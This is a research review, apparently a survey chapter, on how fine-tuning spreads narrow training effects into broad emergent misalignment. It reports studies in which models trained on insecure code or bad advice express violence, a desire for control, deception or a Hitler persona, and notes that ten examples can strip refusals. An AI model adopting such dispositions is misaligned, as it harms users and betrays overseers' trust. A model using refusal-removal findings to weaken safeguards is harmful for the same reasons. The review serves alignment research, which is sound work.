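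After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues keep the first layer and reset the second, so that the network outputs zero before fine-tuning begins. They prove that fine-tuning to an exact fit then minimizes a sum of penalties, one for each direction. The penalty depends on the new weight and on a quantity K that pretraining has set. If both layers start pretraining at the same size and the reset puts the second layer at zero,

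K = 2c × (1 + √(1 + (pretrained weight ÷ c)²))

where c measures the size of the initial weights. The penalty for a new weight z is about z²/(2K) when z is much smaller than K. When z is much larger, the penalty is closer to proportional to the absolute value of z, apart from a logarithmic factor.

For example, when c is 0.001, a new weight of 1 adds about 0.23 to the penalty in a direction where the pretrained weight was 1, and about 2.95, or 13 times as much, in a direction that pretraining did not use. The network therefore tends to fit new data with directions it already uses. When it needs new ones, the nearly proportional penalty leads to a few large weights rather than many small ones.

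The balance between these two preferences depends on the initial weights, and Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes. They call a regime "lazy" if the features barely change during fine-tuning, as in the kernel view, and "rich" if the features adapt.

| Regime | Penalty | New task that suits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Squared new weights, each divided by the size of the pretrained weight | Uses the same directions as pretraining |
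| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate | Uses a small subset of the pretrained directions |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Sum of absolute new weights | Uses a few directions that pretraining did not |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of squared new weights | None of the three above |

The first regime produces spillover even if a training example activates both features equally. If the general feature has a pretrained weight of 9 and the narrow one a weight of 1, the general feature takes 0.9 of the change, as it did with strengths of 3 and 1. Anguita and colleagues prove that dependence on pretraining and preference for few directions limit each other, so no regime has both at their strongest. Making the first layer small relative to the second before pretraining moves the network toward the rich regimes.

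They tested these predictions by pretraining ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then fine-tuning it to tell the other two apart. They repeated this for fifty random pairs of classes. Making the early layers smaller before pretraining generally improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the individual settings did not always rank in the expected order. Fine-tuning also compressed the network's final features into fewer dimensions, nearly all of which came from pretraining, as predicted for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. Smaller early layers also helped with Adam, with a 60/40 split of the classes, and when the new task was telling apart two digits in photographs of house numbers.

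In one-layer transformers pretrained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, smaller initial embeddings generally led to lower error after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was noticeably harder when the new modulus shared no prime factors with the pretraining moduli, which left fewer of the old features useful.

These experiments all measured performance on the new task, not side effects elsewhere. The theory also doesn't cover how fine-tuning changes behavior the model already had, because the reset erases the pretrained outputs. Language model fine-tuning has no such reset. The theory is therefore stronger evidence that pretraining makes some directions easier to move than it is evidence of how far behavior will spread in a particular language model.

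## How many examples it takes to change a model's dispositions

Researchers have shifted the political slant of one language model with 50 training examples, but have trained other models on more than 5,000 examples of insecure code without making them broadly misaligned. This difference comes from the models, the content of the examples, the training settings, and the questions used to test for a change.

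### Insecure code and bad advice

In the original experiment on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues collected 6,000 requests for help with Python code and paired each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They trained GPT-4o on one pass through these pairs, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates as high as 50%.

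Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. Insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depends on what the exchange implies about the assistant that wrote the code.

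Betley and colleagues also trained models on subsets of 500 and 2,000 examples, repeating the examples to keep the number of training steps the same. Models that saw fewer distinct examples were less misaligned. Spillover also grew with the number of distinct examples in the previous section's two-feature model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on eight separate sets of 6,000 incorrect answers, each from one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set made the model more misaligned than insecure code did, while correct answers to the same questions did not make it misaligned. They also varied the share of bad answers within a total of 6,000. Of the mixtures they tried, the smallest numbers of bad answers that caused some misalignment were 1,500 for subtly wrong health answers and 4,500 for insecure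 code.

The format of the examples also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions that return the same advice. Changing only the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across their models and datasets.

Training on insecure code barely affects the alignment of many open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models, both very large, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds than versions trained on secure code. The effect did replicate on GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a new benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences.

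### Smaller datasets without harmful content

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, changed GPT-4.1's behavior with far fewer examples, none of them harmful. They trained the model for three passes over 208 outdated bird names from a 19th-century book, teaching it to give these names when asked for a bird. The model then often answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on current bird names did not have this effect.

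In another experiment, a model was trained on 90 biographical facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and also fit many other people, but training on all of them together made the model take on Hitler's persona and become broadly misaligned.

The bird result is weaker in small open models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on 600 examples of the archaic bird names, with a user's name added to each request. At most 10% of the models' answers to general questions showed a 19th-century persona.

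Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied data closer to what a company might use. They wrote 200 economics questions and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. They also made smaller sets of practical business and workplace advice. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

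After four training passes over one of these sets, GPT-4.1 answered questions on topics absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. Another model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table gives the average change in score from the original model.

| Training set | Examples | Model | Average shift on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
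| Right-leaning economics | 200 | GPT-4.1 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | GPT-4.1 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | GPT-4.1 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | GPT-4.1 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | GPT-4.1 | +0.152 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | Gemma-3 12B | −0.04 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | Gemma-3 12B | +0.09 |

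Training on 50 workplace answers moved GPT-4.1 nearly as far as training on 200 economics answers, so within this range the number of examples poorly predicts the size of the effect. Answers to trivial questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Training on the balanced economics answers also shifted the model to the right, which suggests that the original model was to the left of what the answer-writing model produced as balanced.

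Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. The prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but, for the right-leaning set, little of the shift on other topics.

Some of the other measurements are harder to interpret. The right-leaning economics model's score for extreme content rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions designed to draw out hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions designed to draw out hard-left views. At least part of the increase therefore looks like a greater tendency to go along with leading questions. On OpinionsQA, an outside test based on opinion surveys, the partisan score moved only slightly in the expected directions, from 0.05 to 0.01 for the right-leaning model and from 0.05 to 0.07 for the left-leaning one. Right-leaning models also became somewhat more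 likely to choose literal right turns, which may reflect only an association between words.

A dataset's tone can itself change how a model behaves. Graham and colleagues rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the style of a wellness magazine. After training on them, GPT-4.1 pushed back less against dangerous delusions, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.58. It also scored 0.48 higher for credulity on health questions, but it scored 0.27 higher on the control questions too, so this measure probably picks up writing style as well as belief.

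### Loss of refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Losing refusals is different from gaining a new disposition, although the two can occur together. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that ten examples were enough to remove most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long since replaced. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals, but less.

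Several experiments separate the loss of refusals from broader misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. It complied far more often than the insecure-code model did, yet it rarely gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions. Wang and colleagues trained both the ordinary GPT-4o and a version that had never learned to refuse on incorrect advice. The two became about equally misaligned, so a loss of refusals can't explain the misalignment.

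More recent measurements on open models agree. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Averaged over the datasets, each model's refusal rate changed by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B, whose refusal rate rose the most, still became clearly more deceptive and more hostile to humans.

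Refusals remain easy to weaken by accident. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding by Rim and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5% in models with a standard architecture. Screening the training data for harmful content does not prevent this, because the data contains none.

### Useful changes from small datasets

The same sensitivity lets developers teach a model useful behavior with few examples. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a 65-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained into a capable assistant by training it for 15 passes over 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. In tests with a smaller model, training on 32,000 examples from a single source worked no better than training on 2,000.

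Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a small dataset brings out an ability the model already has.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues extended the claim to mathematical reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five passes on 1,000 problems with worked solutions, and its score on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. Training on 1,000 random problems from the same pool gave only 37%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53%. The difference between 50% and 53% is a single problem, so it isn't meaningful. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

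*LIMO*, by Ye, Huang and colleagues, reports 57% on the same competition after training on 817 examples. An older Qwen model of the same size reached only about 10% with the same data. One would expect this gap if the examples draw on abilities from pretraining, since the newer model was pretrained on much more mathematics.

Reinforcement learning on a single problem can raise a model's math score. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for correct answers to one problem that it attempted many thousands of times. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about as much as when it trained on 1,200 problems. All but 8.6 points of the gain came from giving answers in the expected format.

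Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that even random rewards raised the MATH500 score of the 7-billion-parameter version of the model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

The Qwen results may partly reflect memorized test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and the model completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

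Other studies contradict the stronger claim that fine-tuning can only elicit abilities a model already has. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that a handful of examples is enough to set a model's style, but that its reasoning scores keep improving with more examples. Their models also learned new facts in fine-tuning and used them to answer questions. *ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), describes long reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. The trained model solved some tasks that the original never solved in any number of attempts.

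Both studies used far more data than one problem or a thousand, so they don't contradict the narrower claim that a very small dataset works mainly when the model can almost do the task already. The changes in disposition fit this pattern too, since a model trained on 19th-century books can already write in their style. But the comparison with prompting shows that fine-tuning can strengthen such a tendency much more than a few examples in the prompt do.

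### What a misalignment rate measures

The 20% figure for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was about 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), those 48 include requests for creative writing, medical questions and messages from vulnerable users. The eight selected questions are enough to show that the effect exists. The 6% figure is a better guide to how widely it spreads, though neither figure is the rate in ordinary use.

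The choice of questions matters because the effect weakens as questions get less similar to the training data. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on 822 real user prompts that allow a harmful answer. They measured how far each prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. The models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they used the network layer with the strongest correlation, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

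Grading adds more uncertainty. Another language model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. When *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers with different grading models and threshold rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unusual data. Training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, gave a misalignment rate of 5.9%, and training on toilet-related content gave 4.5%. They treat these figures as a background level that any unusual training data might produce. This background can't explain the original GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o stayed aligned after training on secure code. But a 5% misalignment rate in a small open model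 means little without a similar control.

Some answers are graded as misaligned only because the training topic carries over into them. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on fantasy stories, and it answered a question about scuba diving with rambling fiction. The usual grader marked such answers as misaligned. When Hao and Andrews described the training data to the grader and told it to count only a general change of character, the misalignment rates fell. Betley replied that this matters more for comparing the strength of emergent misalignment between models than for establishing whether it exists.

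The standard questions can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but it gave clearly misaligned answers to two of them when given a system prompt about coding.

Even a well-measured rate of misalignment doesn't show what kind of misalignment a model has. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to measure such differences, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. It excludes items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 training datasets,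 they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

The score for each behavior is the increase in its rate divided by the largest possible increase. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, its score for deception is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 percentage points out of a possible 40.

The usual eight questions predict the average of these scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across 104 fine-tuned models. They are much less informative about individual behaviors. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but a score of 0.18 for discrimination. Training on a mathematics dataset also gave a rate of zero, but a score of 0.31 for deception. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior.

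Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the scores vary between training runs. Some models also became less coherent, and the most misaligned one, Ministral-3-14B, lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability. Some of its wrong answers may reflect lost competence rather than a changed disposition.

### Why the number of examples can mislead

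Training adjusts a model's weights in steps called updates, each based on a small batch of examples. A count of examples leaves out how often the model is trained on each one and how far each update moves the weights.

| Experiment | Distinct examples | Passes | Examples per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4o (Betley and colleagues) | 6,000 | 1 | 4 | 1,500 |
| Insecure code, open models (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 5,400 | 1 | 128 | 43 |
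| Economics, GPT-4.1 (Graham and colleagues) | 200 | 4 | 1 | 800 |
| Worked solutions, Qwen2.5-32B (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1,000 | 5 | 16 | About 315 |

The economics models were trained on a twenty-seventh as many examples as Schreiber and Goldstein's open models but with almost 19 times as many updates. The number of updates isn't a fair measure either, because an update based on 128 examples is less noisy than one based on a single example, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on the same examples at 3% of the default learning rate, misalignment fell by 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task.

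The number of passes over the data also matters. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that suppresses emergent misalignment during one pass, but the misalignment returned when training continued. Superficial features of the data can also distort estimates of how many examples are needed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but response length explained most of this effect.

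How well a model has learned the training data predicts changes in its dispositions better than the number of examples does. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment generally rises as training loss falls, and that changing the learning schedule had little effect on this relationship.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, worked out a formula for it. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then measured the same behavior on other subjects. Across models and learning rates, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a single line:

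z(rate on the other subject) ≈ a + b × z(rate on the training subject)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The constants a and b depend on the behavior and the two subjects. For one of the models, varying the number of examples from 2,048 to 6,144 and the number of passes from one to three mostly moved the model along the line. For a model left out of the calculation, the line predicted unsafe advice less well than sycophancy, with a median R² of 0.67 compared with 0.94.

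Sycophancy appeared at nearly the same rate on new subjects as on the training subject, while unsafe advice generally spread less. If a is −1.5 and b is 0.6, raising the rate on the training subject from 50% to 90% raises the rate elsewhere from 7% to 23%, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 23 points. The late onset of misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein observed could therefore occur even if the two rates followed the same line from the start.

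## Why narrow training data produces broad changes in language models

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often becomes reckless or hostile on other subjects too, even though it could fit its training data by becoming reckless only about medicine. Some researchers think training favors the broad change because it is easier to learn. Others think the data brings out a bad character that the model could already portray. Both could be true. Domingues and colleagues still described the cause as contested in November 2026.

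### Training a model to misbehave on one subject only

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared a broadly misaligned model with one that misbehaved only on medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the broadly misaligned model, which gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

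The narrow version was trained with an added penalty for changing the model's answers in other fields, such as finance. The penalty was the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow behavior alone, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce that result.

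With a weaker penalty, some models looked narrow at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. These models had already learned the broad tendency, but too weakly for it to show. The comparison used only models that stayed narrow under this scaling.

The researchers made the comparison with three kinds of trainable change, each confined to one middle layer. Two were LoRA corrections, of rank 1 and rank 32. The third was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activations, which are the numbers it passes to the next layer.

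Efficiency here means how low the training loss gets for a change of a given size. It was measured by scaling each learned change by a range of factors and recording the loss at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the broad solution's.

Stability is how well a solution withstands noise. If w is the learned change and u is a random change of the same size at right angles to it, the noisy version is

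√(1 − ε²) × w + ε × u

where ε sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the narrow solution's training loss rose more than the broad one's. Similar results held when the LoRA corrections covered all layers.

The narrow model had to satisfy a penalty as well as fit the data, so one would expect it to fit the data less well. A further experiment partly addresses this problem. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow models became broadly misaligned again, which is causal evidence that the penalty was keeping them narrow. The experiment doesn't rule out another narrow solution that fits the data as well as the broad one but that training with this penalty didn't find.

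### Why a conditional rule might fit worse

"Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical". But both rules produce the same answers to medical questions, so it is puzzling that the broad one fits medical training data better. In an online discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that mistakes increase the conditional rule's loss. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a few confident mistakes can add a lot to the loss.

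Suppose a broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. A narrow model gives it 0.95 when it recognizes a question as medical, but only 0.01 in the 5% of cases where it doesn't. The narrow model's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is 0.28.

One reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and that treating doubtful cases as medical probably wouldn't make them praise dictators. Another replied that uncertainty is enough to raise a model's loss, even if the model makes no outright errors. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, so a model following the narrow rule has to hedge, while one following the broad rule does not.

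The researcher presented the idea as a possibility and said that experiments on it were under way. One could test it by checking whether the narrow model's extra loss comes mainly from questions that are less clearly medical.

### Personas

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers and describes many kinds of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns from this text to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, fine-tuning on bad medical advice can change the model's behavior broadly because it changes which character the model portrays, and someone who knowingly gives dangerous medical advice probably behaves badly in other ways too.

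The persona account also explains why training on insecure code no longer changes the model's behavior broadly when the user in the training examples asks for the code for a security class. With that request, the insecure code no longer suggests that its author is malicious.

Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Of its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

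The strongest of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activates on prompts meant to get around a model's rules by telling it to play a role. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

Steering toward these features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are causal evidence that the features can produce and suppress misalignment, but they don't show that fine-tuning works only through them. The toxic persona feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and it increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the answers showed any misalignment. Both of these findings are correlations.

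Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning, where OpenAI's o3-mini produced its own answers and received only a score that rewarded wrong ones. This is evidence against the idea that the fine-tuned models simply picked up the character of the model that wrote the bad advice. In their written reasoning, some of the models trained with reinforcement learning referred to playing a "bad boy" or another persona.

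### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues found the features they studied by comparing a model before and after it became misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead identified persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and then tested their effects.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same responses twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. For each of four fields, Nadaf took the subspace made up of the four main directions of this difference and all their combinations. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. About 82% of what they shared lay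 outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Nadaf then removed or added the persona subspace and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions outside the training topic.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Adding the subspace to the activations of the original model | Up to 45.4%, depending on the amount | None with a random vector of the same size |
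| Removing the subspace from the weight gradients throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

All three results are causal, because Nadaf intervened on the subspace and compared the outcome with a control. Adding the subspace is enough to make this model broadly misaligned without any fine-tuning. At the largest amount in the table, at least 98% of answers were still coherent. Nadaf also cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which removal during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment in models of two other sizes.

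The removal result is harder to interpret because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero, although Nadaf had planned to accept a loss of at most 0.05. The subspace may therefore be necessary for giving bad advice at all, in which case the experiment does little to explain why bad advice spreads. The random subspace may also have been a weak control, since it probably carried less of the model's normal activity.

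When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, misalignment fell by about a third. The fine-tuned model may have other ways of producing misaligned answers, or removal at that stage may be less effective.

The gradient experiment blocked weight changes along the subspace, which had almost no effect. It isn't exactly comparable to the activation experiment, because it trained two types of weight matrix instead of seven. Still, it shows that a model can come to use the persona directions more without its weights moving along them. Changes in an early layer alter the input to every later layer, so they can shift activations in directions that the weight changes don't point in.

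Nadaf also tested whether the model responds to the apparent intent behind the training data from the start, as the persona account suggests. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code presented as educational. The difference was about 7% of the push the two shared, and a step on ordinary chat pushed harder than one on insecure code. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on educational code. These results only weakly support the idea that intent drives the effect, at least in this model.

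Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. In each version, they found the five heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction, and three were the same in all versions. They then replaced the output of all five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

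| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five chosen heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This result is also causal, but it rests on only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

### Whether there is one misalignment direction

Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets arrive at the same direction for general misalignment. Nadaf similarly found that the activations of models trained on medical, financial and sports advice shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly altered models.

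The agreement may depend on how similar the datasets are. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models trained on a wider range of data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

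Li and colleagues also question whether fine-tuned models take on a general evil persona. Fine-tuned models become less harmful on prompts further from the training data, but models told to be evil in a system prompt did not do so consistently. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.08 with the system prompt, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but it is compatible with a persona that the model adopts more strongly in some contexts than in others.

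The persona account defines a persona as a character with consistent traits. Many features could contribute to such a character, so it doesn't have to be a single direction. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that several kinds of features became more active after harmful fine-tuning in every model studied, including those for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

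In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could cause factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviors as any fine-tuned model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that persona directions act as gateways, each giving access to a wide range of behavior already stored in the weights. If so, a persona's behavior depends on much more of the network than its direction.

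The internal evidence isn't always consistent, either. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

### What the original model and the data predict

If many solutions fit the training data equally well, changing the training procedure might lead to a less misaligned one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes a search for such solutions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

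The largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions but about 2 points on 320, so most of the apparent advantage came from testing on too few questions. The search covered one model and one dataset, changed only the learning schedule, and found no fit that was equally good and clearly less misaligned. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the narrow solution has a higher loss.

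The original model's activations partly predicted which questions would draw harmful answers after fine-tuning. A statistical model using only these activations explained 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions. The training data must also matter, because different datasets produced noticeably different patterns of scores.

The researchers also compared how fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts. They used the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts to reconstruct the shift on each test prompt. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7–0.9 to the actual shifts. Test prompts whose activations before fine-tuning overlapped more with those of the training prompts tended to shift more like the training prompts. In a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap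 with random directions. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts accounted for only 26%.

All of these findings are correlations. They show that the spread of misalignment is partly predictable, but the researchers did not alter the overlap to see whether the spread would change.

### How well the minimum-change theory fits

In the linear theory of fine-tuning, a narrow example has broad effects when the smallest weight change that fits it, measured by the sum of squared changes, is mostly a change to the weight on a general feature. The efficiency measurement tests this idea almost directly, and the result matched the prediction. The test is inexact because the theory compares solutions that fit the data perfectly, while the broad and narrow models had different training losses. Fine-tuning also usually uses Adam, which does not minimize the sum of squared changes.

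The theory also predicts the stability result. In the earlier example with a general and a narrow feature, both the smallest change and the purely narrow one raise the score by 1. With noise of ε = 0.1, the smallest change still raises it by 0.995, but the narrow one raises it by about 0.7 or 1.3, depending on the sign of the noise. The narrow change is larger, so it receives more noise, and that noise falls on the general feature, to which the score is very sensitive. A difference in efficiency can therefore produce a difference in stability, so stability is not fully independent evidence.

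Stability may also not determine which solution training finds. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) describes networks trained on modular arithmetic with a method that favors solutions insensitive to small weight changes. On its own, the method produced very stable networks that memorized their training data without learning the general rule. They learned the rule only when training also penalized large weights.

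The correlations between prompts fit the theory more loosely. The theory makes a prediction about gradient overlap, but Li and colleagues and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* measured the overlap or distance of activations. These measures are often related to gradient overlap, but these studies did not test whether gradient overlap predicts the spread of misalignment.

The theory also implies that training on only a few distinct examples should cause less spillover. Soligo and colleagues did get narrow misalignment by training repeatedly on about four examples with the rank-1 correction, or 15 to 25 with the rank-32 correction. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave their misaligned answers in Mandarin, so the narrower effect may partly reflect weaker learning.

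Nadaf found that a model's loss curved about seven times as sharply along persona-related weight directions as along random ones. This is evidence against the idea that training moves a model along persona directions because the loss barely changes there. It fits the linear theory, in which a feature is strong if a small weight change has a large effect. However, Nadaf derived the persona directions from the weight changes of models that were already misaligned, and did not check whether harmless fine-tuning also favors sharply curved directions.

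A small change in weights can cause a large change in behavior. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, the broad solution used weights more efficiently than the narrow one, yet its predictions diverged from the original model's about twice as much, even on medical questions. The weight changes also don't have to resemble the persona directions. In the models Nadaf examined, the component of the weight change along the persona subspace was only 0.3% of the total.

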